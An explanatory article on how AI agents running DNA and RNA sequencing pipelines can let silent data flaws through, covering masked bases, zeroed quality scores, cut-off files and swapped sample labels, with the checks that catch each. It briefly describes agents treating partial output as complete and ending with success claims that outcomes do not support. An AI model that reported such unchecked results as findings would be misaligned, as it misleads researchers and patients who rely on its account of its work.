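# AI agents and flawed sequencing data: how errors pass unnoticed and how to catch them

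## What an agent does with sequencing data, and what can be wrong with it

DNA sequencing determines the order of the four bases, A, C, G and T, in a sample of DNA. RNA sequencing does the same for RNA, usually after an enzyme has copied it into DNA, and shows which genes were active in a tissue and how active they were. Most sequencing machines produce millions of short sequences, called reads, because they cannot read a chromosome from end to end. Software then has to work out where each read came from and what the reads imply, such as that a patient carries a certain mutation or that a drug raises the activity of a certain gene.

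A pipeline is the chain of programs that turns raw reads into such a result. Until recently, a bioinformatician wrote and supervised the pipeline. Now an AI agent (a language model with software that lets it run commands, read files and act over many steps) can run the whole analysis from a plain-English request. Qiu, Lyra and Goecks (2026) report in *Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy* that biomedical scientists increasingly use agents such as Claude Code and Codex for this work.

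Pipelines often finish even when the input is bad, such as when half a file is missing or the reads come from a different patient than the one on the label. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which describes one agent system for bioinformatics, warns that a small mistake at an early stage can affect the entire analysis while the final result still looks fine.

### Reads and quality scores

To sequence a blood sample, a laboratory extracts its DNA or RNA, breaks it into fragments and usually loads them into the machine alongside other samples. A sample sheet lists which is which. The machine's software writes the reads to FASTQ files, which are text files that store each read with one quality score per base. According to *FastQ Files*, a help page from Illumina, a large maker of sequencing machines, each file takes its name from the sample sheet. So if someone swaps two names on the sheet,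 the software produces two sound files under the wrong names.

Here is a complete FASTQ record for one short read, from Illumina's *FASTQ Files*:

```
@SIM:1:FCX:1:15:6329:1045 1:N:0:2
TCGCACTCAACGCCCTGCATATGACAAGACAGAATC
+
<>;##=><9=AAAAAAAAAA9#:<#<;<<<????#=
```

The top line identifies the read by its instrument (SIM), run, flow cell (the slide where the reaction takes place), lane, tile and two coordinates on that tile. The part after the space gives the read number, an N because the read passed the machine's own filter, a zero because it is not a control, and the sample's number on the sheet. The line does not give the donor, the tissue or the treatment.

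The next line holds the 36 bases. An N on this line would mean that a base is unknown or that someone has masked it, and is unrelated to the N above it. The plus sign marks the end of the sequence. The last line holds 36 characters, one score for each base.

These are Phred scores. *The Sanger FASTQ file format for sequences with quality scores* (Cock, Fields and colleagues, 2010) defines a base's score as Q = −10 × log₁₀(P), where P is the estimated probability that the base is wrong. Equivalently, P = 10^(−Q/10). To store each score as one character, the software adds 33 and writes the character with that number in ASCII, the standard numbering of keyboard characters.

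| Character | Phred score | Probability that the base is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ! | 0 | 1 |
| # | 2 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.01 |
| ? | 30 | 0.001 |

In the record above, the fourth and fifth bases (C and A) carry a "#", so each is more likely wrong than right. In a sample record from the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), the sixth base, an N, also carries a "#".

Taken literally, a score of 0, written as "!", marks a base as worse than a blind guess. A guess among four letters is wrong three times in four, which corresponds to a score of about 1.2. Cock and colleagues nevertheless put the valid range at 0 to 93 and require that the quality line be as long as the sequence. A file in which every score is "!" can therefore be valid FASTQ, regardless of how a given program handles it.

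### From reads to variants or counts

The next steps are quality control and trimming. A program such as FastQC summarises the quality scores and other features of the reads, and a trimmer such as fastp cuts off low-quality ends and removes adapters, the synthetic DNA that the laboratory attached to the fragments.

Then an aligner compares each read with a reference genome, a standard sequence for the species, and records the best-matching position. Some programs for RNA skip the full alignment and instead check which genes in an index share the read's k-mers, which are runs of k consecutive bases. This is fast, but a single unknown base (N) can leave a short read with no intact k-mers. A read of 36 bases holds only six k-mers of length 31, and an N in the middle of the read falls in all six.

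The next step differs for DNA and RNA. For DNA, a variant caller lists the positions where the sample appears to differ from the reference. For RNA, the pipeline counts reads per gene and builds a count matrix. Bioconductor's *Analyzing RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, the guide to a standard statistics package, defines the entry in row i and column j as the number of reads that belong to gene i in sample j.

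A count matrix does not record whether column 4 is a treated patient or a control. That information is in the metadata, which lists each sample's donor, tissue, treatment, sex and species, and is usually added late in the analysis. The community project nf-core maintains a widely used RNA pipeline that turns FASTQ files into a count matrix but does not compare the samples statistically. DESeq2 does that comparison, and it takes the metadata as a separate table whose rows must be in the same order as the matrix's columns.

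The joins depend on small conventions that are easy to trip over:

- The nf-core pipeline treats rows of its input sheet that share a sample name as repeat runs of one sample, and merges them. One typing error can therefore blend two people into a single column.
- Unless the user names a baseline, DESeq2 compares groups in alphabetical order. With groups named "treated" and "untreated", the treated samples become the baseline, and a gene that the drug switches on appears with a negative sign. (The package does print the direction of the comparison above the results table, for anyone who looks.)

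### What an agent adds to a fixed pipeline

In a conventional pipeline, a developer sets the steps in advance, and they run in the same order whatever their results. Corpas, Guio and Fatumo (2026), in *Agentic genomics*, say an agent differs because it makes decisions during the run, choosing tools and settings, handling errors and evaluating outputs. To test whether a system is an agent, they propose disturbing an intermediate result, for instance by making a tool return an unexpected error. If the system doesn't change course, they don't count it as an agent.

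Their full definition is narrow, since it also requires the agent to work from a library of validated operations. Most people use the word more loosely. In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus its harness, which is a more useful definition for anyone working with general coding agents. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and working directory. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), describes how the two divide the work. The model only takes in and produces text, so it can request a command but can't run it. The harness runs each command, feeds the output back to the model, and determines when to stop this loop.

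The model works from text in its context, which includes the request, the file names and whatever the commands print. A dataset of forty million reads is not in that context, so if no command prints the average quality or the share of Ns, the model never receives that information, however much genomics it was trained on.

Corpas and colleagues describe a typical run as an illustration, without reporting measurements. A researcher supplies FASTQ files from a patient and both parents and asks for variants that might explain a disease. The agent chooses fastp for trimming, BWA-MEM2 for alignment and two variant callers to check against each other. BWA-MEM2 stops with an error because the reference genome index is in an incompatible format. The agent reads the error message, rebuilds the index and resumes the alignment without human involvement.

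That is a real advantage over a fixed pipeline, which would have stopped and waited for someone. The repair was also harmless, because rebuilding an index doesn't change the patient's reads. But the agent made the repair in response to an error message. When a flaw produces no message, the agent has nothing to react to unless it looks for problems itself. Corpas and colleagues describe the corresponding risk that an agent may pass over a borderline quality measure that an experienced analyst would have stopped to investigate.

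### What an exit code covers

Besides messages, the one other routine sign an agent has that a step went well is the exit code, a number every program returns when it ends. According to GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, a page of the manual for the Bash shell, zero means success and any other value, up to 255, means failure. A code of 127 means the shell could not find the command, and 126 means it found the command but could not execute it. If a signal numbered N killed the program, the code is 128 + N.

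All of these describe the program rather than the data. If an aligner receives a million reads consisting entirely of Ns, aligns none of them and writes a well-formed file of unaligned reads, it has worked as designed and returns an exit code of zero.

The exit code doesn't even report every crash. Bioinformaticians often join commands with a pipe, for example to send an aligner's output straight into a sorting program. GNU's *3.2.3 Pipelines* explains that a pipeline returns only the exit code of its last command, unless the user has turned on the pipefail option. If the aligner crashes halfway and the sorter sorts the reads it has received, the pipeline can return zero with half the reads missing.

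An agent's closing message is even weaker evidence. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. With sequencing, checking that the output exists isn't enough, because a variant file can be present and correctly formatted but still be wrong.

### Three kinds of flaw

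A silent error is a wrong result that comes with no error message or warning. The chance of one depends a good deal on what is wrong with the input, and it helps to sort flaws by where the evidence of them can be found.

**Unreadable files.** Some files break the rules of their format. Cock and colleagues published a set of FASTQ files that any program ought to reject, with truncated reads, quality lines of the wrong length and characters that cannot be scores. A program usually stops with an error when it cannot parse a file, but this depends on someone having written the check. Corpas and colleagues report that when a computational biologist audited ClawBio, a library of genomics operations for agents, one operation returned "all-normal" results for an empty file, including recommended dosages for 51 drugs. When they tested the current release with empty, malformed and content-free files,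 it halted each time with an explicit error and a non-zero exit code.

**Damaged values.** Other files follow the format but have lost information they should carry. Someone may have masked most of the bases with N, a conversion may have set all the quality scores to "!", or the file may end early, between two records. Programs usually accept such files, but anyone can detect the damage by counting the Ns, averaging the quality scores, or comparing the number of reads with the number the laboratory ordered. The results also often have few variants or low counts.

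Sparse results can reveal a problem only if someone asks why they are sparse. When nobody does, an agent may treat partial output as complete evidence, so a modest limitation in one tool leads to a wrong conclusion. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) calls this "silent amplification." For example, an agent might find no harmful variant in a half-empty file and report that the patient has none.

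**False meaning.** The remaining files are normal except that their contents don't match their labels. Swapped samples are the obvious example. Another is mixed reference genomes. GRCh37 and GRCh38 are two releases of the human reference genome that number positions differently, and Corpas and colleagues warn that an agent chaining tools with different defaults could mix them. The variant calls would then have incorrect positions but still pass format validation.

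Quality scores can go wrong in the same way. Some older Illumina software added 64 to each score before storing it as a character, where the standard adds 33. In such a file the letter B stands for a score of 2, which means the base is probably wrong. Under the standard rule, the same letter is read as a score of 33, which means a chance of error of about 1 in 2,000. Cock and colleagues concluded that nobody can reliably identify the variant from the file alone, so the analyst has to find out which software version produced it. Newer Illumina files use 33, so this problem now mainly affects old data.

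A user called knholm describes such an error in the support-forum thread *DESeq2 generating different DEGs based on the order of samples*. knholm had rearranged the table of sample information between two analyses and got a completely different list of genes, with no error message. This puzzled Michael Love, who develops the package, at first, because DESeq2 checks that the samples are in the same order in the table and the counts. But the check compares row names, and knholm had put the sample names in an ordinary column. Once they were row names, the program stopped and printed both orders. Nine of the twelve samples had been matched to another sample's row.

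Neither gene list looked wrong on its own. knholm noticed the problem only because there happened to be two lists to compare. Someone who had run the analysis only once, with the rearranged table, would have had no reason to doubt the result.

False meaning, such as a wrong sample label, is the hardest flaw to see because the data itself is sound. The file passes a format check, and its quality scores are good because the sequencing was good. The results look like real biology because they are, but they come from the wrong person or the wrong group. Inspecting the file alone can't show whether its label is true, since the label came from a sample sheet or a spreadsheet and the reads don't contain it. Someone has to compare the data with a fact from outside the file, for instance by checking whether a sample labelled female contains reads from a Y chromosome. An agent can run that comparison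 in a few minutes, but the pipeline will finish without it and no error message will prompt the agent to do it.

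## Checking damaged reads: masked bases, zero quality scores and cut-off files

If nobody checks the Ns, the quality scores or the number of reads, a damaged file enters the pipeline unnoticed. At best, a program stops with an error. The pipeline may also produce a valid but empty output, such as a variant file with a proper header and no variants. At worst, it produces a plausible but wrong result, such as a count matrix in which every number is too low. The outcome depends on the amount of damage and the tools in the pipeline, so the same file can crash one analysis and pass through another without an error.

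Some programs do report useful errors. colin893 (2023), in *Too few assignation of fragments to transcripts in the index*, reported an RNA pipeline that failed on one single-cell sample. Salmon, a program that estimates gene activity, had assigned only 3 fragments to known transcripts, below its minimum of 10. The error message suggested that the reference didn't match the sample or that the sample was very bad. But the minimum is so low that a sample of twenty million fragments would pass with eleven assigned.

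### Where Ns come from

When a sequencer can't identify a base with enough confidence, it normally writes an N, according to the FastQC manual page *Per Base N Content*. A few Ns are normal, especially near the end of a read. Large numbers usually come with a general loss of quality. Sometimes they cluster at a few positions near the start instead, because the fragments have a very lopsided mix of bases there and the base-calling software makes poor calls.

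People also put Ns in. Masking software can write N over bases that the machine read perfectly well, for example to hide a patient's own DNA in a sample taken for its bacteria. (Researchers have also masked reads on purpose to see whether agents notice.)

Quality scores help distinguish Ns produced by the sequencer from Ns added by masking. A sequencer that fails to identify a base normally gives it a low score, like the "#" under the N in the AMP's sample record. An N with a score of 37 probably means software changed the base but not its score. Ns spaced evenly along the read also suggest masking, since failures during a run tend to affect particular positions.

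In *FASTQC*, Eddie asked a forum about whole-genome reads with Ns concentrated around base 120. The quality scores dipped at the same place, which fits a problem during the run. In *RNAseq fastqc*, mcfb had a more puzzling report that failed for Ns at bases 95 to 99, although the scores there were above 32.

FastQC's thresholds may explain that second case. The program warns when more than 5% of reads have an N at any one position, and marks a failure above 20%. Its *Per Base Sequence Quality* test uses the median and lower quartile of the scores. If 22% of reads have a low-scoring N at base 97, the file fails the N test, but the lower quartile falls among the other 78% of reads and stays high. So a good quality plot doesn't rule out a lot of Ns. FastQC also only marks the failure in a report, which the next program in the pipeline doesn't read.

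### How masking destroys k-mers

A 150-base read contains 150 − 31 + 1 = 120 overlapping k-mers of length 31. If software masks each base independently with probability p, the probability that all 31 bases of a given k-mer stay unmasked is (1 − p)³¹, so a read keeps 120 × (1 − p)³¹ intact k-mers on average.

At 10% masking, the probability is 0.9³¹, or about 0.038, so about 4.6 of the 120 survive. At 90%, the probability is 10⁻³¹, so practically none survive in any file of realistic size.

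The table below adds the share of reads that keep at least one intact k-mer and the share that would pass the default N limit of the trimmer fastp, which is five Ns per read according to Debian's manual page.

| Bases masked | Intact 31-mers per read | Reads with at least one | Reads with five Ns or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 24 | 90% | 23% |
| 10% | 4.6 | 43% | 0.2% |
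| 20% | 0.12 | 2% | practically none |
| 90% | practically none | practically none | practically none |

The average of 4.6 intact k-mers per read is a little misleading, because they overlap and so occur in runs. At 10% masking, 57% of reads have none and the rest have about eleven each.

Salmon's documentation recommends an index with k = 31 for reads of 75 bases or more, and 31 bases is then the shortest match the program accepts. At 10% masking, at most 43% of reads can map. The true share would be lower, since Salmon also discards mappings whose alignment score is below a set fraction of the maximum. A gene with thousands of reads would still look active, while a gene with five could drop to zero and look switched off. Statistics packages such as DESeq2 adjust for differences in total reads between samples, which makes the loss harder to spot and the wrong result plausible. At 90% masking,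 Salmon would fall short of its ten-fragment minimum and stop, which makes the heavier damage easier to notice.

The same documentation suggests a slightly smaller k when the mapping rate is lower than expected. This is reasonable advice for short reads, but an agent that follows it with masked data will get a better mapping rate without finding the Ns. At 10% masking, reducing k from 31 to 21 nearly triples each k-mer's chance of containing no Ns, from 0.038 to 0.109.

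If fastp runs first, it discards almost all the reads because it drops any with more than five Ns. At 10% masking, the average read has 15 Ns, and only about 1 in 500 has five or fewer. With paired reads, one bad read removes the pair, so roughly 4 pairs in a million get through, or about 74 out of 20 million. Those 74 are nearly intact and could be enough to meet Salmon's minimum, in which case the pipeline would finish with a count matrix that is almost all zeros.

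FastQC would give this file a warning but not fail it, because 10% lies between its two thresholds. If 4% of bases were masked at every position, it would give no warning, although 72% of the 31-mers would be lost.

DNA aligners tolerate more masking. BWA-MEM, the predecessor of BWA-MEM2, starts from exact matches of at least 19 bases by default, according to manpath.be's *bwa(1)*, and BWA's *Manual Reference Pages* put the minimum score for printing an alignment at 30. At 10% masking, about 93% of reads still have an unmasked stretch of 19 bases, so BWA-MEM could report a fairly high mapping rate for a file from which Salmon loses more than half the reads. At 90% masking, the average read has only 15 known bases, which is too few for BWA-MEM to find a starting match either.

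Kraken 2, which uses k-mers to identify the species a read comes from, doesn't look up k-mers that contain an N or count them in its confidence score. Debian's *Kraken 2 Manual* gives the example of a read with 52 k-mers, 31 of which contain an unknown base. Of the other 21, 16 match the bacterium *E. coli*, so the score is 16/21, or 0.76. If the masked k-mers counted, it would be 16/52, or 0.31. The rule makes sense because an N isn't evidence against *E. coli*, but it means that a high confidence score doesn't show that the read was in good condition. With heavy masking, most reads end up unclassified, and a search for a pathogen can come back negative because so few k-mers are left to look up.

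### Zero quality scores on intact bases

Scores usually go missing in a conversion. The simpler FASTA format stores sequences without scores, so a script that turns FASTA into FASTQ has to fill the fourth line with a placeholder, such as "!". Galaxy Training Network's *Why don't the aligned read files have quality scores?* notes that some pipelines require FASTQ but never use the scores, so any filler will work. Researchers who have only the sequences might also be tempted to invent scores when submitting to the Sequence Read Archive (SRA), the main public store of raw reads, because NCBI's *File Format Guide* requires per-base scores for every submission.

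The bases in such a file can all be correct, in which case programs that count k-mers will give the same results as with the original scores. In the forum thread *Does salmon use phred scores while pseudoaligning (and/or validating mapping)?*, Rob, a Salmon developer, answered that Salmon doesn't use them. He explained that if a base inside a long exact match is wrong, it is almost certainly wrong everywhere the read maps, so its score helps little in choosing the best place. Kraken 2 can take scores into account, but Ubuntu's manual page gives its default minimum as 0, which every base meets.

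A variant caller treats the same file very differently. HaplotypeCaller, a widely used caller in the GATK toolkit, ignores bases with scores below 10 by default, according to the Broad Institute's *Call germline SNPs and indels via local re-assembly of haplotypes*. ManKier's *bcftools* gives a minimum of 13 for the caller bcftools, but it also lists 13 as a setting of the old 1.12 release, so the current default may be lower. Some bcftools presets for particular machines go down to 1, but even that still excludes bases with a score of zero.

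A DNA analysis of a zeroed file could therefore go like this:

1. BWA-MEM places the reads by their sequence, and the mapping rate looks excellent.
2. HaplotypeCaller applies its nine default read filters, which remove duplicates, unmapped reads and so on. None of them removes a read for low base scores, so the reads pass.
3. The caller then ignores every base, because every score is below 10.
4. It writes a valid variant file with no variants and returns an exit code of zero.

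"No variants found" would then sound like a negative result for the patient, although the caller had no usable base to examine. HaplotypeCaller lists only variants by default, so its output omits both positions that match the reference and positions without data. Its GVCF mode also records the strength of the evidence that the remaining positions match the reference, and bcftools can write a similar file with the depth of coverage. Either file would distinguish matching positions from those without data.

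An empty variant list from a whole human genome can't be a biological result. HaplotypeCaller's default settings assume that a person's two copies of a chromosome differ at about 1 base in 1,000, which is about three million positions across the genome.

Running fastp before Salmon changes the outcome here too. By default, fastp discards a read when more than 40% of its bases score below 15, so it would discard every read in a file whose quality scores are all zero. Salmon would then receive no reads, although it would have produced correct counts from the same file without fastp.

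Lowering the caller's quality threshold to zero, like overwriting the bad scores with good ones, produces variant calls without adding any information about which bases are right. It can also bring back duplicate bases. When the two reads of a pair overlap, the same piece of DNA has been read twice, and Samtools (2025) sets one copy's score to zero so that the quality filter drops it. According to its manual, those bases reappear when the minimum is zero.

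### A damaged control sample

So far the damage has hidden things. If it hits a control sample, it can make things appear.

To find the mutations a tumour has acquired, a laboratory sequences both the tumour and healthy tissue from the same patient, often blood. Both samples contain the patient's inherited differences from the reference genome. Only the tumour contains the new mutations, so the analysis removes whatever the two samples have in common.

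Suppose the sequencing covers 30 million bases and the patient has about one inherited difference per 1,000 bases, or 30,000 in total. The tumour has also acquired 150 mutations. The caller finds 30,150 differences in the tumour and 30,000 in the blood. Removing the differences found in both leaves the 150 acquired mutations.

If every score in the blood sample is zero, the caller finds no differences there to remove, and all 30,150 appear as new mutations. That's 200 false ones for each real one. The tumour file is undamaged, so checking it alone would not reveal the problem.

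An experienced analyst would probably question a count of 30,150, so partial damage is more dangerous. If the caller misses just 5% of the inherited differences in the blood, it reports 1,500 of them as tumour mutations along with the 150 real ones. The total of 1,650 is 55 per million bases. That is high, but some tumours with faulty DNA repair have that many, so a report could wrongly describe this tumour as one of them.

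Real pipelines have some protection. The Broad Institute advises against using HaplotypeCaller for tumours and recommends the related program Mutect2, which can also filter out variants that are common in the population. This filter would remove most of the inherited differences, but rare ones would remain, and a reader of the report would pick out a rare variant in a cancer gene.

Two useful signs are the number of inherited variants in the control, which should be in the tens of thousands here, and the share of reads that carry each supposed mutation. A variant inherited from one parent appears in about half the reads, while a tumour mutation often appears in fewer, because tumour samples usually contain some healthy cells. If most of the "new" mutations appear in about half the reads, the control is worth rechecking.

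### When uniform scores are legitimate

Stopping at every file with identical scores would be a mistake, because the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs the SRA in the United States, offers a smaller format called SRA Lite that gives every base in a read the same score. NCBI's *SRA Data Formats* explains that the score is 30 if the read passes and 3 if it doesn't. In FASTQ, these scores appear as lines of "?" or "$".

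If the submitted file records the machine's pass or fail mark for a read, NCBI keeps it. Otherwise, it rejects a read if more than half of its scores are below 20, or if the read begins or ends with a run of more than 10 such scores. The format makes the typical file about 60% smaller.

Raygozak, a forum user who had downloaded such files, saw only question marks and asked whether someone had already trimmed the reads. The question marks can appear without any trimming, and the files are fine for many analyses. The download tools still include the rejected reads by default, but fastp would discard them and HaplotypeCaller would ignore their bases.

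Some information is lost, though, because a read can pass with up to half its bases scoring below 20, and each of those bases then gets a score of 30. FastQC will then draw a flawless quality plot for reads that may have been mediocre. The version with full scores, which NCBI also keeps, is better for finding rare mutations.

Long-read machines, which produce reads of thousands of bases, use quality scores differently. Some long-read files, such as the unprocessed reads from PacBio's Sequel machines, carry a filler score at every base. The bcftools preset for Oxford Nanopore reads sets a minimum score of 5, and the one for newer Nanopore data sets a minimum of 1, so a cutoff that suits Illumina reads could discard good long-read data.

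The file's origin therefore matters. A file from the SRA whose quality scores are all 30 or 3 is almost certainly SRA Lite. That format never contains zeros, so a file whose scores are all "!" (zero) needs another explanation. If such a file came straight from an Illumina machine, something has destroyed the scores.

### Cut-off files and unequal pairs

Most Illumina runs read each fragment from both ends and store the two reads in separate files in the same order, so the tenth record in one file pairs with the tenth in the other. An interrupted download or a full disk can cut one file short.

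Whether anyone notices a cut-off file depends partly on where the cut falls. In *BWA aligner error*, MAPK posted a BWA-MEM run that stopped with exit code 1 because two paired reads had different names. One name ended in "2314:18" and the other in "2314:18428:92556", so the first seems to have lost its last few characters. A cut between two records wouldn't leave a shortened name to cause this mismatch.

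BWA-MEM can be quiet about other kinds of damage. In the thread *paired reads have different names (bwa-mem)*, one user tried it on a pair in which one read's score line differed in length from its sequence. The program returned a warning that the first file had fewer sequences. In *Error, fewer reads in file specified with -2*, another user gave the same files to two aligners. Bowtie2 reported that one file had fewer reads, and BWA-MEM showed no error. (Bowtie2's message didn't settle matters either, since by the user's account the program was still running more than a week later.)

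The download tool can also create the mismatch. A thread on Bioconductor's support site, *Error: Input Files have different Amount of Reads*, traces one case to NCBI's fastq-dump. The dataset had 25,258,105 read pairs, but the tool rejected 813 reads because they were empty, and one file came out 813 records short. Fastq-dump printed the number of rejected reads at the end of a long list of network errors and carried on. The person who found the cause pointed to the split-3 setting, which would have avoided the problem.

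Any difference between the two read counts is a reason to stop, even if it is only 813 reads, or 0.003% of the total. The reads are paired by their position in the two files, so one missing record moves every later read in the shorter file up one place. A single gap near the top can mismatch almost all 25 million pairs.

If both paired files end at the same record, the read counts agree and the pairs still match, so the only fault is the missing reads. The same thing happens when someone makes a small test subset and forgets to switch back to the full data. Illumina reads aren't in genome order, so losing half of them roughly halves the coverage everywhere, and the pipeline finds fewer variants. If the reads have been aligned and sorted by position, a cut removes the last chromosomes entirely.

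The command `gzip -t` detects a compressed file that stops partway through. It can't detect data that was cut off before the file was compressed. Only comparing the number of reads with the expected number can reveal that.

### What to measure first

These measurements need only ordinary tools and can all come before any biological interpretation. The values for Ns assume 150-base reads and even masking.

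| Measurement | Value | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reads, compared with the number expected | Far fewer | A cut-off file or a forgotten test subset |
| Lines in the FASTQ file, divided by four | A remainder | The file ends in the middle of a record |
| Reads in the first and second file of a pair | Any difference | Wrong pairing, possibly for most reads |
| Share of Ns at each position | High at a few positions | A problem during the run |
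| | 4% or more at every position | Probable masking; most 31-mers are gone |
| Scores of the N bases | About 2 | The machine could not identify the base |
| | High | Software masked the base later |
| Different scores in the file | Only 30 and 3 | Probably SRA Lite |
| | Only 0 | Lost scores, or filler in some long-read data |
| Reads left after trimming | Almost none | Many Ns or very low scores in the input |
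| Inherited variants in a human control | None, or far fewer than expected | Too few usable bases; don't use it as a control yet |

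## Checking labels: swapped samples, wrong metadata and misnamed references

A file that passes every check for damage can still come from the wrong patient. Programs don't detect the mismatch because they treat the label as text. Someone has to compare the label with what the reads show, such as the donor's sex or the species.

### How labels go wrong

Some mix-ups start at the laboratory bench. Simply Statistics' *Sample mix-ups in datasets from large studies* (2012) describes a case that the statistician Karl Broman presented in a talk. Someone had apparently skipped one sample while pipetting, which shifted more than 50 samples one place from their labels.

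Deleting a spreadsheet cell can also mislabel samples, because if the values below it move up, each one ends up beside the wrong sample. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, recall a dataset in which one deleted cell had mixed up the annotation for about a third of the data. In another study, most of the sample names were off by three, probably because someone had left out three files.

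If a table codes "resistant" as 0 and "sensitive" as 1 and the next person assumes the opposite, every sample switches groups, which can reverse the study's findings even though nobody mistyped anything. Baggerly and Coombes now check their own group's work for such codes and for pairs of tables with no shared column to join them on. They also look for commands that sort one column and leave the others in place, a mistake an agent could make in a single line of code.

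### How often it happens

*Whose sample is it anyway?* (Toker, Feng and colleagues, 2016) checked the recorded sex of 4,160 human samples against genes whose activity differs between the sexes. The samples came from 70 public datasets, all made with microarrays, an older technology for measuring gene activity. The recorded sex didn't match the gene activity in only 83 samples (2%), but those samples came from 32 of the 70 datasets (46%).

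The average dataset had 59 samples. If each sample had an independent 2% chance of a mismatch, about 70% of datasets that size would contain at least one. The real figure is lower, which suggests that mismatches cluster, although differences in dataset size explain some of the gap. Clustering makes sense because swapping a man's sample with a woman's produces two mismatches at once.

A mismatch can also mean that someone recorded the wrong sex for the right sample. Toker and colleagues could tell the two explanations apart in one case because four laboratories had studied brain tissue from the same collection of people. An error in the shared records would have appeared in every dataset that included the person. Two of the datasets had mismatches, but in different people, and those people's samples matched their recorded sex in the other datasets that included them, which suggests that samples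 were swapped.

Other surveys of research data give similar figures. Grinberg (2015), in *Highlight report*, describes work by Lohr and colleagues, who found annotation errors in 40% of 45 datasets. Flynn, Chang and Altman (2021), in *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data*, covered both RNA sequencing and microarrays. In human studies that included both sexes, they estimated that 3% of samples had the wrong label and that 52% of studies had at least one mislabeled sample. For mice, the figures were 2% and 26%.

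Clinical laboratories do better. Hu, Korchina and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic sex validation for sample tracking in next-generation sequencing clinical testing*, found 110 sex mismatches among 25,015 samples, or 0.44%. None of the errors arose inside the sequencing laboratories. The causes were:

| Cause | Samples |
|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete information on the request form | 46 |
| Wrong sample shipped, or an error during DNA extraction | 8 |
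| Stem cell or bone marrow transplant | 8 |
| Transgender participant | 4 |
| Unexplained | 44 |

In the transplant cases, the labels were correct. A bone marrow transplant replaces the patient's blood cells with the donor's, so a woman with a male donor can have a man's DNA in her blood.

These surveys miss many swaps, because exchanging two samples from people of the same sex leaves the recorded sex correct. With equal numbers of men and women, about half of random swaps go undetected. Doubling the whole mismatch rate would overcorrect for this, because it also includes cases where the wrong sex was entered on a form, and those always show up as mismatches. In Hu and colleagues' data, the shipping and extraction errors and the unexplained cases total 52 samples, or 0.2%. Doubling only those gives an estimate of about 0.4% of samples that came from someone else.

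Broman, Keller and colleagues (2015), in *Identification and Correction of Sample Mix-Ups in Expression Genetic Data*, found mix-ups in 18% of the genotype samples from a cross of more than 500 mice. *DRAMS*, which describes a program for correcting mix-ups, reports 201 in one brain project, or 12.5% of its data. Both projects had known trouble, so these rates show how bad mix-ups can get and aren't typical. For an ordinary research dataset, the 3% average that *Idéfix* quotes is a more sensible starting guess. For diagnostic laboratories, *Idéfix* gives 0.01% to 0.1%.

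### What a swap does to the result

Suppose a study compares n treated samples with n controls, and someone swaps s samples from each group with s from the other. Let a be a gene's average activity in the true controls and b its average in the truly treated samples. The group labelled "control" now has an expected mean of ((n − s)a + sb)/n, and the group labelled "treated" has ((n − s)b + sa)/n. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

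(1 − 2s/n) × (b − a)

| Samples per group | Swapped from each | Share of the true difference that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | −100% |

So one swap can ruin a small study, though it hardly matters in a large one. The loss is worse than the table shows, because a swap also makes each group more varied. Suppose a gene's activity is 9, 10 and 11 in three controls and 15, 16 and 17 in three treated samples. The averages differ by 6, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.002. If someone swaps the 10 and the 16, the difference falls to 2 and the p-value rises to 0.53. The analyst would conclude that the drug doesn't affect this gene.

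If someone reverses all the labels, the difference becomes −6 and the p-value is still 0.002. Every gene that the drug switches on appears to be switched off, with the same statistical confidence. The samples still form two neat groups on a plot, whereas a partial mix-up would leave a few samples in the wrong group, which an analyst or agent might notice.

Swapping two treated samples doesn't change a simple comparison of the treated and untreated groups. But if the results go back to individual patients, any swap gives two people the wrong report.

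### Sex-specific genes

Women usually have two X chromosomes, and their cells switch one of them off. The gene *XIST* is active only on the switched-off X, while *RPS4Y1* and *DDX3Y* are on the Y chromosome. RNA from a woman should therefore show high *XIST* activity and almost none from the Y genes, and RNA from a man should show the reverse.

| *XIST* | Y genes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
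| High | Near zero | Female |
| Near zero | High | Male |
| High | High | A mixture of two people's samples, or a donor with XXY chromosomes |
| Near zero | Near zero | Cells that have lost the Y chromosome, a tumour with altered *XIST*, or poor data |

This works only for RNA, since men carry the *XIST* gene in their DNA too. For DNA, the equivalent test counts reads that align to the X and Y chromosomes.

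In *4 tests before you trust vibe-coded results*, Tang (2026) recommends these genes as a control for anyone who relies on AI-written analysis code. If the pattern flips, Tang advises checking the sample labels first.

The test needs a recorded sex to compare with, and Flynn and colleagues found none for 71% of the human microarray samples in their collection. The test is also less reliable for cell lines, which are cells that laboratories keep growing for years, because they often lose the Y chromosome. In the same survey, 38% of samples from male cell lines looked female. The genes are much more reliable for patient tissue. In *Large-scale automated detection reveals pervasive sex imbalance in biomedical research*, Valtadoros, Hicks and colleagues (2026) used nine genes on about 30,000 samples with curated labels and matched the label in 97% of cases. They treated the remaining 3% as errors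 by the test. Toker and colleagues would probably have suspected some of those labels, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a swap.

When a sample's recorded sex doesn't match its genes, correcting the sex column is a poor response. If someone swapped the tubes, the diagnosis, age and treatment in that row are also wrong, and the edit removes the only visible sign of the swap. Toker and colleagues argue that even one mismatch should prompt a review of how the study tracked all its samples.

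### Genotype matching between files

A genotype is the pair of bases that a person has at one position, one from each parent. A small set of positions is enough to identify someone. Suppose two versions of a base, A and G, are equally common at a position. People then have AA, AG or GG with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so two unrelated people have the same genotype with probability 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 3/8. The chance that they match at 20 independent positions is (3/8)²⁰, or about 3 in a billion. Hu and colleagues also say that 20 informative positions are enough. For full siblings, the chance is about 3 in 100,000. Identical twins have the same genotype at almost every position, so comparing genotypes can't tell them apart.

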